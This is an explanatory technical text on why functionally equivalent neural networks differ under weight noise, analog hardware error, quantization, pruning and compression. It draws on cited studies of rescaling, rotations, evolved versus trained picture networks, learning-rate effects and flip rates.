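Weight noise is easier to analyze than training because it involves no optimizer and no new data. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight gave the slope ab a standard deviation of about 0.28 at (a, b) = (2, 2) and about 0.80 at (8, 0.5). In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived the general result for linear networks with two layers of weights, then tested whether something similar holds for ReLU networks.

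### Four families of solutions

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ turns the input x into a vector of hidden activities, and W₂ turns that vector into the output. Braun and colleagues considered all pairs of W₁ and W₂ that give the lowest possible mean squared error on a training set, and described four families of these solutions.

The families differ even in a small network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, which computes b(ax₁ + cx₂). The only training example has the input (4, 0) and the target 16. The network fits it whenever ab = 4, and c can take any value because the second input is zero. In the table, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix W, and X is the matrix of all training inputs.

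| Family | Quantity minimized, among weights that fit the training data best | Weights in the example (up to sign) |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | ab = 4, any c |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | ab = 4, c = 0 |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = 1, b = 4, any c |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | a = 2, b = 2, c = 0 |

All least-squares solutions, including the minimum weight-norm solutions, are exactly equivalent. General and minimum representation-norm solutions need to agree only on the training inputs and their combinations. In the example, two networks with different values of c give different outputs whenever x₂ is not zero, so they are equivalent only on tested inputs. If the training inputs cover every direction of the input space, all four families compute the same function.

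### Input noise and weight noise

Suppose we add random noise ξ to the input, with mean zero and variance σₓ² in each coordinate. The output changes by W₂W₁ξ, which raises the expected loss by

½σₓ²‖W₂W₁‖²

The effect of input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function the network computes, so exactly equivalent networks tolerate input noise equally well. In the example, ‖W₂W₁‖² is 16 + b²c², which is smallest when c = 0. The least-squares solutions are the ones that minimize the expected loss under input noise.

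Weight noise adds a random matrix to each layer, Ξ₁ to W₁ and Ξ₂ to W₂. The output becomes

(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂W₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

The last three terms are errors. Because the noise is independent and has mean zero, their cross products average to zero, and only their squared sizes contribute to the expected loss. With P training examples, N_h hidden units, N_o outputs, and noise variances σ₁² and σ₂² in the two layers, the expected loss rises by

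(1/2P)·(σ₁²‖X‖²‖W₂‖² + σ₂²N_o‖W₁X‖² + σ₁²σ₂²N_hN_o‖X‖²)

The first term comes from noise in W₁, which W₂ passes on to the output. The second comes from noise in W₂, which multiplies the hidden activities W₁X. The third doesn't depend on the weights. Rescaling can make W₂ smaller and W₁X larger without changing their product, so the same weight noise can hurt one network much more than another that computes the same function.

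Braun and colleagues assumed that σ₁² is proportional to 1/‖X‖² and σ₂² to 1/N_o. The first two terms then have equal coefficients, so minimizing the expected loss reduces to minimizing ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². The solutions that do this are exactly the minimum representation-norm solutions. Braun and colleagues note that without the scaling, their results hold up to multiplicative constants.

Those constants can change which weights are best. In the example, equal noise variance σ² in both layers adds 8σ²(a² + b²) to the expected loss, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the weights. That is 64σ² at (a, b) = (2, 2) and 136σ² at (1, 4). If the noise variance is instead s for b and s/16 for a, as the scaling assumption requires, the increase is 34s at (2, 2) and 16s at (1, 4), so the order reverses. The pair (8, 0.5) is much worse in both cases, at 514σ² and 512s.

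In general, equal noise in both layers favors a minimum representation-norm solution with one common factor shifted between W₁ and W₂. This factor changes the size of the hidden vectors but not their arrangement. Braun and colleagues were most interested in the arrangement, which they described by the inner products between the hidden vectors for each pair of training inputs. The training data fix all of these inner products in the two minimum-norm families, but in the other two the hidden vectors can have almost any arrangement. To demonstrate this, they found optimal weights for a task with 16 items in a hierarchy of categories that made the hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

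A linear network can therefore have an arbitrary hidden layer and still tolerate input noise as well as any other network. It can also have the lowest possible error on a second dataset, because that error depends only on the product W₂W₁. But it can tolerate weight noise as well as possible only if its hidden layer reflects the task.

### The test on ReLU networks

Nobody has a complete list of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues made equivalent networks by changing trained ones. They trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, starting from eight random initializations with small weights, and changed each network in four ways. They then added noise to the inputs or the weights and measured the test error.

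| Change | Inputs on which it preserves the outputs | Effect of the change under input noise | Effect of the change under weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the hidden units | All | None | Error rises faster |
| Adding nuisance units, with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | All | None | Error rises faster |
| Duplicating the hidden units and halving their outgoing weights | All | None | Error rises faster, but less than with the two changes above |
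| Adding weights in input directions absent from the training data | Only those with nothing in these directions | Error rises faster | None |

The first three changes preserve the function exactly, so any difference between these networks under weight noise must come from their weights. The fourth change preserves the function only on the tested inputs. For example, if a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights connected to it can take any value without affecting the training outputs. Input noise puts random values into such pixels and reveals that the functions already differed. Weight noise has no extra effect on this version because the pixels stay blank.

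Duplicating a unit increases the effect of weight noise comparatively little, as an example with a single ReLU unit shows. Suppose the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 2 and its input is 1. As in the two-weight network, the same noise gives its output a spread of about 0.28, or 0.80 after rescaling by a factor of 4. Adding a nuisance unit with the same activity raises the spread from 0.28 to 0.35, because noise turns the nuisance unit's zero outgoing weight into a small random one. Duplicating the original unit instead raises the spread to only 0.32, because the noise in the two incoming weights partly averages out, even though the network now has two noisy outgoing weights.

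The MNIST results show that the effect exists, but its size depends on the experimenters' choices. A larger rescaling factor or more nuisance units would increase the damage from noise. Two of the changes also enlarge the network, so the noise disturbs more weights. Only the rescaling comparison uses exactly equivalent networks of the same size. Braun and colleagues constructed the differences themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how much separately trained networks would differ in their tolerance of noise.

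### Noise on analog hardware

Weight noise is a practical problem for analog chips, which can store each weight as a physical quantity such as an electrical conductance but don't hold these values exactly. How much the choice among equivalent sets of weights matters depends on how the size of the errors relates to the size of the weights.

Rescaling changes how much damage the noise does if every weight has an error of the same typical size, as the formulas above assume, but not if each weight's error is proportional to its own size. For example, with errors of 5% in each weight, the slope of f(x) = abx has a spread of about 0.28 at both (2, 2) and (8, 0.5).

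In a third case, a chip scales each layer so that its largest weight uses the full range of the devices. Errors of a fixed size on the device then correspond to a fixed fraction of the layer's largest weight, so rescaling the units in a layer changes the effect of the noise only if the units are rescaled by different factors. Suppose the function is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, both slopes equal 4, and the errors are 5% of the largest weight in each layer. If both slopes are stored as (2, 2), each has a spread of about 0.28. If the first is stored as (8, 0.5) and the second as (2, 2), the largest weights in the two layers are 8 and 2, so the errors are 0.4 and 0.1, and each slope has a spread of about 0.82. Rescaling the first unit makes the second noisier too, even though the second unit's own weights have not changed.

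An engineer could therefore reduce the damage by rescaling a ReLU network's units to make better use of the range before loading the network onto such a chip. The example can't be used to estimate how much a large language model would gain, because that depends on how uneven its weights are after training and on how the chip groups and scales them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can differ in what kind of change a disturbed weight produces, as well as in how much the output changes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center and outputs the pixel's color, so running it on every pixel draws the picture.

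One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked one or more of 15 images, and the software mutated and combined the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Over many generations, several users bred a picture of a skull this way. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form without changing its computation. To make the second network, they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture.

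The two skull images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then swept single weights, moving one weight through a range of values and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained copy, the sweeps distorted the skull and broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem around, while in the trained copy, sweeps that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. Networks with only ReLU units, trained on the same three pictures,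 had similarly disordered hidden units.

These results led them to propose the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. A representation is fractured if the network encodes one regularity several times in separate places, as when it stores the two halves of a symmetric face separately. It is entangled if features that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. According to the hypothesis, conventional training toward a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, which may make a network worse at generalizing, creating and learning new things.

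The skull networks are equivalent at most on the tested inputs. Gradient descent fitted the copy to a 256-by-256 pixel grid, and a small error can remain even there. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which revisits the butterfly, describes the trained copy's image as nearly identical to the original. An error too small to see is unlikely to explain why one skull opens its mouth and the other falls apart, but comparing these networks is a less strict test than comparing rescaled copies.

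For both networks, Kumar and colleagues looked for sweeps to publish that showed the network at its best while being broadly representative of most of the others. They released the full set, so readers can check the choice, but they judged the sweeps by eye and gave no score for how orderly each one was.

### Could the order be hidden in another basis?

An orderly change to the picture might require several weights to move together, in which case sweeping one weight at a time would miss it. The function |x| gives a simple illustration. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to explain the hypothesis, which they had helped to propose. Here are two ways to compute it, with k, k₁ and k₂ all equal to 1:

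f(x) = k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

g(x) = k₁·ReLU(x) + k₂·ReLU(−x)

Raising k to 1.1 makes both sides of f steeper and keeps the function symmetric. Raising k₁ to 1.1 makes only the right side of g steeper. Raising k₁ and k₂ by the same amount, a diagonal move in weight space, makes both sides of g steeper and keeps it symmetric too. A researcher who varied one weight at a time would miss this and wrongly conclude that g's slope cannot change symmetrically.

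Kumar and colleagues give two replies to this objection. First, they re-expressed each layer of the trained skull network in terms of its principal components, the directions along which its activities vary most. The result looked slightly more organized, but still far less so than the evolved network. They acknowledge that this is only one of many changes of basis. Second, they moved whole columns of a weight matrix in random directions, which amounts to sweeping one weight in a randomly chosen basis. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, while the trained one still produced distortions.

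The random sweeps are good evidence that the trained network doesn't have symmetry built into it throughout. For small changes, the effect of moving several weights is the sum of their separate effects, so if every direction in some basis preserved symmetry, every random direction would too. But the sweeps can't rule out a few orderly directions among many disorderly ones. In g, a random change to k₁ and k₂ almost always breaks the symmetry, even though moving along the diagonal preserves it. The sweeps are also poor evidence about whether features are factored, since a random direction would mix the mouth with the eyes even if each had its own direction.

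### How far the skull result extends

Picbreeder's networks had an advantage in this test. The site produced each generation by mutating weights, and people kept the images they liked. A network whose mutants were usually wrecked would have left few descendants. Breeding therefore favored networks that change in attractive ways when their weights move, which is what the sweeps measure. Kumar and colleagues describe the evolved networks as resilient to harmful mutations. The trained copy faced no such pressure, because its loss depended only on the picture. A copy trained by gradient descent with noise added to its weights would be a useful control. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of open-ended search from the effect of selection under mutation.

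*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a partial replication from a new run of Picbreeder, in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, replaced the human users. Sweeping the weights of a skull network from this run changed the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But the weights did not control separate features such as the eyes or the mouth. Smooth responses to weight changes and separate control of features may therefore have different causes, though this evidence comes from one network.

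In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues asked whether gradient descent could find more orderly networks if it started with the right architecture. They kept the evolved network's wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them with Adam. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetric, but the result was fragile and never matched the evolved network. Kumar and colleagues had found that gradient descent got stuck when they trained the evolved network's original sparse architecture, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the setup.

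Do and colleagues also replaced judgment by eye with a score. They disturbed each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to judge whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the picture still passed. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. A method that repeatedly removed one of two similar units and retrained the rest scored above zero on all three, and in one case it reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Other methods that kept the same number of weights did not give comparable results. Each picture's score peaked at a particular depth.

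These results count against the idea that gradient descent always produces disorder, but the score measures only part of what Kumar and colleagues described. A weight counts as a success if changing it barely affects the picture, or if it alters several features at once but leaves the skull recognizable. The score also depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the weights, so rescaling the weights could change a network's score even if its function stayed the same.

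It is also unclear how far the skull result applies to larger models. A picture network has such a small input space that a researcher can inspect its output and every hidden unit across the whole image, which is impossible for a language model. Kumar and colleagues offer their networks as an analogy and support it with examples of inconsistent behavior. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, answered correctly. GPT-3's error is consistent with a fractured representation of addition, but it is a flaw in the function itself, which anyone can find by asking the right question. The trained skull network differs because its picture has no visible flaw, and the disorder shows only when someone inspects its hidden units or changes its weights.

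## Why do quantization and pruning depend on the choice of weights?

Quantization disturbs every weight slightly, much as noise does, but the largest weight in a set determines how far rounding can move the others. Pruning usually depends on size even more directly, because the standard rule removes the smallest weights. Rescaling and rotating a network change which weights are large or small without changing its function, so they can change how much damage quantization and pruning do.

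### Rounding to a shared grid

To quantize a set of weights, a program lays out a grid of evenly spaced values and rounds each weight to the nearest one. In symmetric quantization with N bits, the size of the largest weight, w_max, sets the spacing:

step = w_max / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Quantization represents each weight as a whole number of steps, with one step size stored for the whole set of weights. At 8 bits there are 127 steps on each side of zero, but at 4 bits there are only 7.

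At 4 bits, the quantization grid for the weights 0.7, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 has a step of 0.1, so it contains all four. If the first weight is 7 instead of 0.7, the step grows to 1 and the other three weights round to zero. Engineers call such an unusually large value an outlier.

Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025), in *OptRot*, give a bound on the damage. For a matrix of m × n weights rounded to b bits, the mean squared error in the layer's outputs is at most

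mn·h·(w_max / (2^b − 1))²

Here h is the mean squared size of the layer's inputs along the direction where it is largest. Doubling the largest weight quadruples the bound, which is about the same effect as using one fewer bit. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound.

### When a separate scale absorbs a rescaling

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, rounding both weights to the same grid of whole numbers kept the slope of 4 at (2, 2) but changed it to 0 or 8 at (8, 0.5). This difference disappears if each layer has its own step size, set by its largest weight. Each layer in this network has only one weight, so its grid always contains that weight.

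With several hidden units, the effect of rescaling on quantization depends on which weights share a step. A unit's incoming weights form a row of the first layer's matrix, and its outgoing weights form a column of the second layer's matrix. Many systems give each row, or output channel, its own step. When rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 10, the step for that row is also multiplied by 10, so each weight in the row rounds to the same number of steps as before.

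Using a separate quantization step for each row doesn't solve the problem for the outgoing weights, because each row of the second matrix contains one weight from every hidden unit. Suppose an output unit receives input from two hidden units, each with weight 1. If we divide the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 16, we must multiply its outgoing weight by 16 to keep the function the same, so the outgoing weights become 16 and 1. At 4 bits, the step rises from about 0.14 to about 2.3, so the second weight rounds to zero and the second hidden unit no longer affects the output.

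If every hidden unit has the same factor, even one step per matrix compensates for the change, as on the analog chips that scale each layer to its largest weight. A depthwise convolution also avoids the problem, because each output channel reads only one input channel, so no two units' outgoing weights share a row. Many methods for language models use a separate step for each small group of weights within a row, so an outlier worsens the rounding only in its own group. With these methods, even permuting the hidden units can alter the result of rounding, because it changes which weights share a group.

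### Equalizing successive layers

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) uses rescaling to prepare image networks for rounding with a single step per matrix, because some hardware doesn't support a step per channel. If a unit's largest incoming weight is r₁ and its largest outgoing weight is r₂, the method divides the incoming weights by √(r₁/r₂) and multiplies the outgoing weights by the same factor, so both maxima become √(r₁r₂). If r₁ is 8 and r₂ is 0.5, for example, the factor is 4 and both maxima become 2. In a deeper network, the method repeats this for each pair of connected layers until the weights converge.

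Nagel and colleagues tested it on MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones, using ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network's activation function cuts off each unit's output at 6. This fixed cutoff breaks the rescaling symmetry, so they first replaced the function with ordinary ReLU, which barely changed the accuracy.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Accuracy at full precision | Accuracy at 8 bits |
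|---|---|---|
| With ReLU | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| With ReLU, after equalization | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| Original, with a separate step per channel | 71.72% | 70.65% |

The networks in the first two rows are exactly equivalent, yet after rounding, one has accuracy close to random guessing and the other is within two percentage points of full precision. Some of this difference could come from the activations, because the experiment also rounded them to 8 bits and rescaling a unit changes the size of its activation. But giving each channel's weights their own step recovered slightly more accuracy without rescaling, which suggests that the weights were the main problem.

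Part of the damage came from rounding errors that shifted channels' average outputs up or down. Each channel of a depthwise layer in this network has only nine weights, so their rounding errors often don't cancel. Subtracting the expected shift from the biases raised the unequalized network's 8-bit accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%.

MobileNetV2 is an extreme case because the weights in some of its channels are far larger than in others. ResNet-18 lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy when Nagel and colleagues rounded it to 8 bits with one step size per matrix, so choosing better weights could recover little. At 6 bits, the same rounding gave 63.8% accuracy, while their full method, which combines equalization with the bias correction, gave 66.3%.

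### Rotating outliers away

Rotating a transformer's residual stream doesn't affect training with SGD, or the average damage from adding Gaussian noise of equal variance to every weight. It does change the damage from rounding the weights, because rounding, like Adam, treats each coordinate separately.

At 4 bits, the weights (7, 0.4) round to (7, 0), an error of 0.4. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (5.23, 4.67), which rounds to (5.23, 4.49), an error of 0.18. A rotation can also create an outlier. For example, rotating (4, 4) by 45 degrees gives (5.66, 0). But in a model with thousands of coordinates, a random rotation mixes so many values that large outliers rarely remain.

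Three methods choose the rotation in different ways:

- QuaRot, which Saleh Ashkboos and co-workers introduced in 2024, uses random Hadamard matrices. The entries of a Hadamard matrix differ only in sign, so every new coordinate mixes all the old ones in equal proportion.
- Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, learn the rotation. They keep the original weights fixed and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the quantized network on sample text.
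- OptRot minimizes the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights and needs no data. A rotation can't change the sum of squares, but it can spread that sum more evenly. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4) both have a sum of squares of 64, while their fourth powers add up to 4,096 and 1,024.

Gadhikar and colleagues compared these methods on Llama models. They rounded only the weights, to 4 bits, using GPTQ, which adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the errors made so far. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with average accuracy on six reasoning tests in brackets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

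| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 9.76 (56.8%) | 7.81 (64.7%) | 6.24 (70.3%) |
| 4 bits, no rotation | 13.86 (49.4%) | 11.78 (56.3%) | 7.47 (67.4%) |
| 4 bits, QuaRot | 10.79 (55.3%) | 8.36 (63.5%) | 6.72 (69.2%) |
| 4 bits, SpinQuant | 10.73 (54.9%) | 8.37 (63.1%) | 6.71 (69.5%) |
| 4 bits, OptRot | 10.62 (55.7%) | 8.28 (63.4%) | 6.64 (69.5%) |

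Any of these rotations gives most of the benefit. On the largest model, rounding raises perplexity by 1.23 without rotation, by 0.48 with QuaRot and by 0.40 with OptRot. The benefit varies between models. For Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, QuaRot cut the perplexity after rounding from 39.25 to 17.75, compared with 16.62 at full precision. For the version with 4 billion weights, the perplexity after rounding was 14.43 with or without QuaRot, although the rotated model's predictions stayed closer to those of the original.

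One rotation in this setup requires an extra computation while the model runs, as well as a change of weights. It rotates the input to the last matrix of each feed-forward block (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately), and it can't be merged into the preceding weights because a nonlinear function sits just before that matrix. At full precision, the model still computes the same function. According to Gadhikar and colleagues, OptRot keeps its advantage over the other methods without this extra step.

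### Rounding the activations as well

Unlike rounding the weights, which happens once and produces a new set of weights, rounding the activations happens for every input and changes the computation itself. Networks that compute exactly the same function can still respond differently to activation rounding, because rescaling and rotation change the hidden activations. In language models, a few activation coordinates are often much larger than the rest.

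SmoothQuant, a method from 2022, shrinks large activation coordinates by dividing each one by a factor and multiplying the weights applied to it by the same factor. This preserves the function but can create outliers in the weights. When Liu and colleagues rounded both weights and activations of the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits, SmoothQuant raised average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 35.1% to 57.7%, compared with 72.9% at full precision. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it lowered the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model from 62.4% to 58.9% but raised that of the middle-sized one from 57.3% to 63.6%. The best scaling factors therefore depend on the model and on the precision of its weights and activations.

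Liu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of rotation matters. They applied 100 random rotations to the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, and rounded its weights and activations to 4 bits. The rotated models were equivalent before rounding, but afterward the best was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst on the reasoning tests. When they used random Hadamard matrices instead, the gap was 6 points.

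Most of the 13-point spread probably comes from rounding the activations, so it doesn't measure how much rotation affects weight rounding alone. In a separate test on random rotations, accuracy was 62.5% ± 0.8 when Liu and colleagues rounded only the weights and 49.4% ± 2.8 when they rounded the activations too.

Learning the rotation helped considerably. With the weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, the same model scored 36.8% using GPTQ without rotations and 56.0% using learned rotations that merge into the weights. Adding Hadamard rotations while the model ran, which changed the computation as well as the weights, raised the score to 64.0%, close to the full-precision score of 66.9%.

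No single rotation is best for every kind of rounding. When Gadhikar and colleagues rounded the activations to 4 bits as well, OptRot did worse than SpinQuant and often worse than QuaRot. They suspect that activation outliers matter most at that precision, and that reducing weight outliers makes the activations harder to round.

### Removing the smallest weights

Magnitude pruning can remove an important weight because its partner in the next layer is large. In a linear network with two hidden units, f(x) = a₁b₁x + a₂b₂x, the weight pairs (1.73, 1.73) and (1, 1) contribute slopes of about 3 and 1, for a total of about 4. Pruning either of the smallest weights, the 1s, disables the second unit and leaves a slope of about 3.

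Rescaling the first unit to (0.5, 6) keeps its slope contribution at 3, so the function is the same, but the smallest weight is now 0.5. Removing that weight disables the first unit and leaves a slope of 1. Pruning the smallest weight therefore removes a quarter of the slope from the original network but three-quarters from the rescaled one.

In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that doesn't have this problem. For each path from input to output, they multiply the weights along it and take the absolute value. A weight's score is the sum of these products over all the paths that pass through it. Rescaling doesn't change the products, so it doesn't change the scores. In the example, both weights of the first unit score 3 and both weights of the second score 1, whichever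 version the network uses, so pruning by this score always leaves a slope of 3.

Removing a set of weights is guaranteed to change the outputs by at most the sum of their scores, multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest input coordinate. This bound can be loose. For example, removing both weights of the second unit, whose scores sum to 2, changes the output by only 1 at x = 1.

To test the score, Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 67.7% accuracy. In some runs, they then rescaled channels inside the network's blocks by factors chosen at random from 1, 128 and 4,096, which didn't change the function the network computes. After choosing which weights to remove, they reset the remaining ones to their values from early in the original training and retrained the network. The rescaling could therefore affect the final accuracy only by changing which weights they removed.

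| Share of weights removed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path score, with or without rescaling | 68.6% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| Magnitude, without rescaling | 69.0% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Magnitude, after random rescaling | 68.8% | 68.7% | 63.1% | 57.5% | 15.8% |

With 80% of the weights removed, rescaling lowered the accuracy of magnitude pruning by about 50 percentage points. Rescaling had divided many outgoing weights by 128 or 4,096, so magnitude pruning removed them early, however much they mattered to the function. Without rescaling, magnitude pruning did slightly better than the path score at every pruning level. The size of a weight after ordinary training therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to its importance, at least in this network. With factors as large as 4,096, the test shows how badly magnitude pruning can fail but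 doesn't measure how badly it usually fails.

Another family of methods scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would rise if that weight were set to zero. In theory, rescaling doesn't change these scores either, but Gonon and colleagues found that it does change the approximations used in practice.

### The size of the stored file

Equivalent networks can also compress to files of different sizes, even without rounding or pruning. A general-purpose file compressor looks for repeated patterns in the stored bytes, and reordering or rescaling the units changes those patterns. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) searched among networks equivalent to SmolLM2, a small language model, for the one that compressed best. The search included rescaling by powers of two, which computers can usually do without rounding error.

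The best exact equivalent he found saved 14,416 bytes in a compressed file of about 208.5 million bytes, or 0.007%. He shrank a larger version by up to 23.4%, but only by changing the function slightly, for example by clearing the last few bits of the weights and setting some weights to zero. The choice among exact equivalents matters much less for compressed size than it did for MobileNetV2's accuracy at 8 bits.

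### How training affects rounding

Engineers rarely start from a deliberately rescaled network, so it also matters how easy a model is to quantize after ordinary training. In 2024, two groups, one led by Tanishq Kumar and the other by Xu Ouyang, proposed formulas called scaling laws to predict the damage from rounding. Both concluded that a language model of a given size becomes harder to quantize as it trains on more data. If so, rounding would become less useful as training sets grow.

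*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes most of this effect to the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. The learning rate usually falls toward zero at the end of training. A model that has seen more data has often also gone further through this decay, so the effect of the data is easy to confuse with the effect of the learning rate.

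Researchers rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from openly released models to 3 or 4 bits and measured the percentage increase in loss, or quantization error. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion weights and was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. During this phase, its quantization error rose early and then stayed nearly flat. When the learning rate began to fall, the error rose far above any earlier level, even though the loss before rounding was improving.

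Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues separated the effects of data and learning rate more directly in a controlled experiment. They trained a model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. At several points, starting at 12 billion tokens, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to finish its training. All the finished models had similar quantization error, despite having seen very different amounts of data.

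They also repeated the experiment by Kumar's group. With the original cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, the error grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, the error didn't grow in the model with 160 million weights but still grew slowly in the one with 70 million. The amount of data may therefore have some effect of its own, though a smaller one than the scaling laws imply.

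The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a higher peak learning rate produced a lower loss and a lower quantization error than a constant rate followed by decay.

The comparison with the most closely matched scores was between models trained at peak learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003. At similar loss before rounding, the models trained at the higher rate degraded less when rounded. More weight decay had a similar but weaker effect. These models compute different functions, so unlike the equalized MobileNetV2, they can't show that the difference comes from how the weights encode the function.

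Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also reduced the loss from rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of the 160-million-weight model. The averaged models were worse at full precision than those that finished with a lower learning rate, but as good or better at 3 bits. Someone who planned to round the weights but compared the models only at full precision would therefore have chosen the wrong one. SmolLM3's developers made their released model by averaging two checkpoints, and it lost less from 3-bit rounding than either checkpoint did.

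Sharpness may explain these results. In the controlled runs, as the learning rate fell, the loss became more sharply curved around the weights and the quantization error rose. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared models trained at different peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights further in the high-rate models but raised their loss less, because the loss was flatter around them. They offer sharpness as a hypothesis, since their experiments did not change it independently of the learning rate.

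## What does compression damage when accuracy holds?

A compressed model that keeps its accuracy may still answer individual questions differently from the original. The table shows two models answering the same ten multiple-choice questions.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | C | B | D | A | C | B | D | A | C |
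| Original model | A | C | B | D | A | C | B | A | C | D |
| Compressed model | A | C | D | D | A | B | B | D | A | B |

Both models got seven questions right. Compression made the answers to questions 3 and 6 wrong and the answers to questions 8 and 9 right, so the changes cancelled out. On question 10, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

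change in accuracy = newly right − newly wrong

flip rate = newly right + newly wrong

Here accuracy changes by 20% − 20% = 0, while the flip rate is 40%. If we also count question 10, half of the answers changed.

### Early evidence from pruned image classifiers

The results in this part date from 2019 to 2022 and concern networks much smaller than current language models. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, 2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, at each of several pruning levels. They removed the smallest weights during training and tested the networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each image, they compared the label most of the pruned networks gave with the label most of the unpruned networks gave.

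| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly more or less than the average | Images whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

The last row gives a baseline for the others. Rounding to 16 bits is nearly harmless, so most of its 2,019 changed images probably reflect differences between training runs. The significance test would also flag about 50 classes by chance. Compared with this baseline, pruning half of the weights clearly affected some classes more than others but changed few extra images. Pruning 90% of the weights had a much clearer effect on images, but it also lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

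The changed images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a study, 85 participants judged that 44% of the changed images required a choice between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They also judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images, so some of the apparent damage was on images whose correct answer was already in doubt.

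Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked whether the damage falls on particular groups of people. They trained ResNet-18 to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%.

| Error | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
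|---|---|---|
| Labeling a non-blond person blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Missing a blond person | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |

The first kind of error rose by half for men and doubled for older men, but rose only 6% for women. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall performance. The second kind of error doesn't fit this conclusion, because it rose more for blond women than for blond men, who are far rarer in the data. Total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

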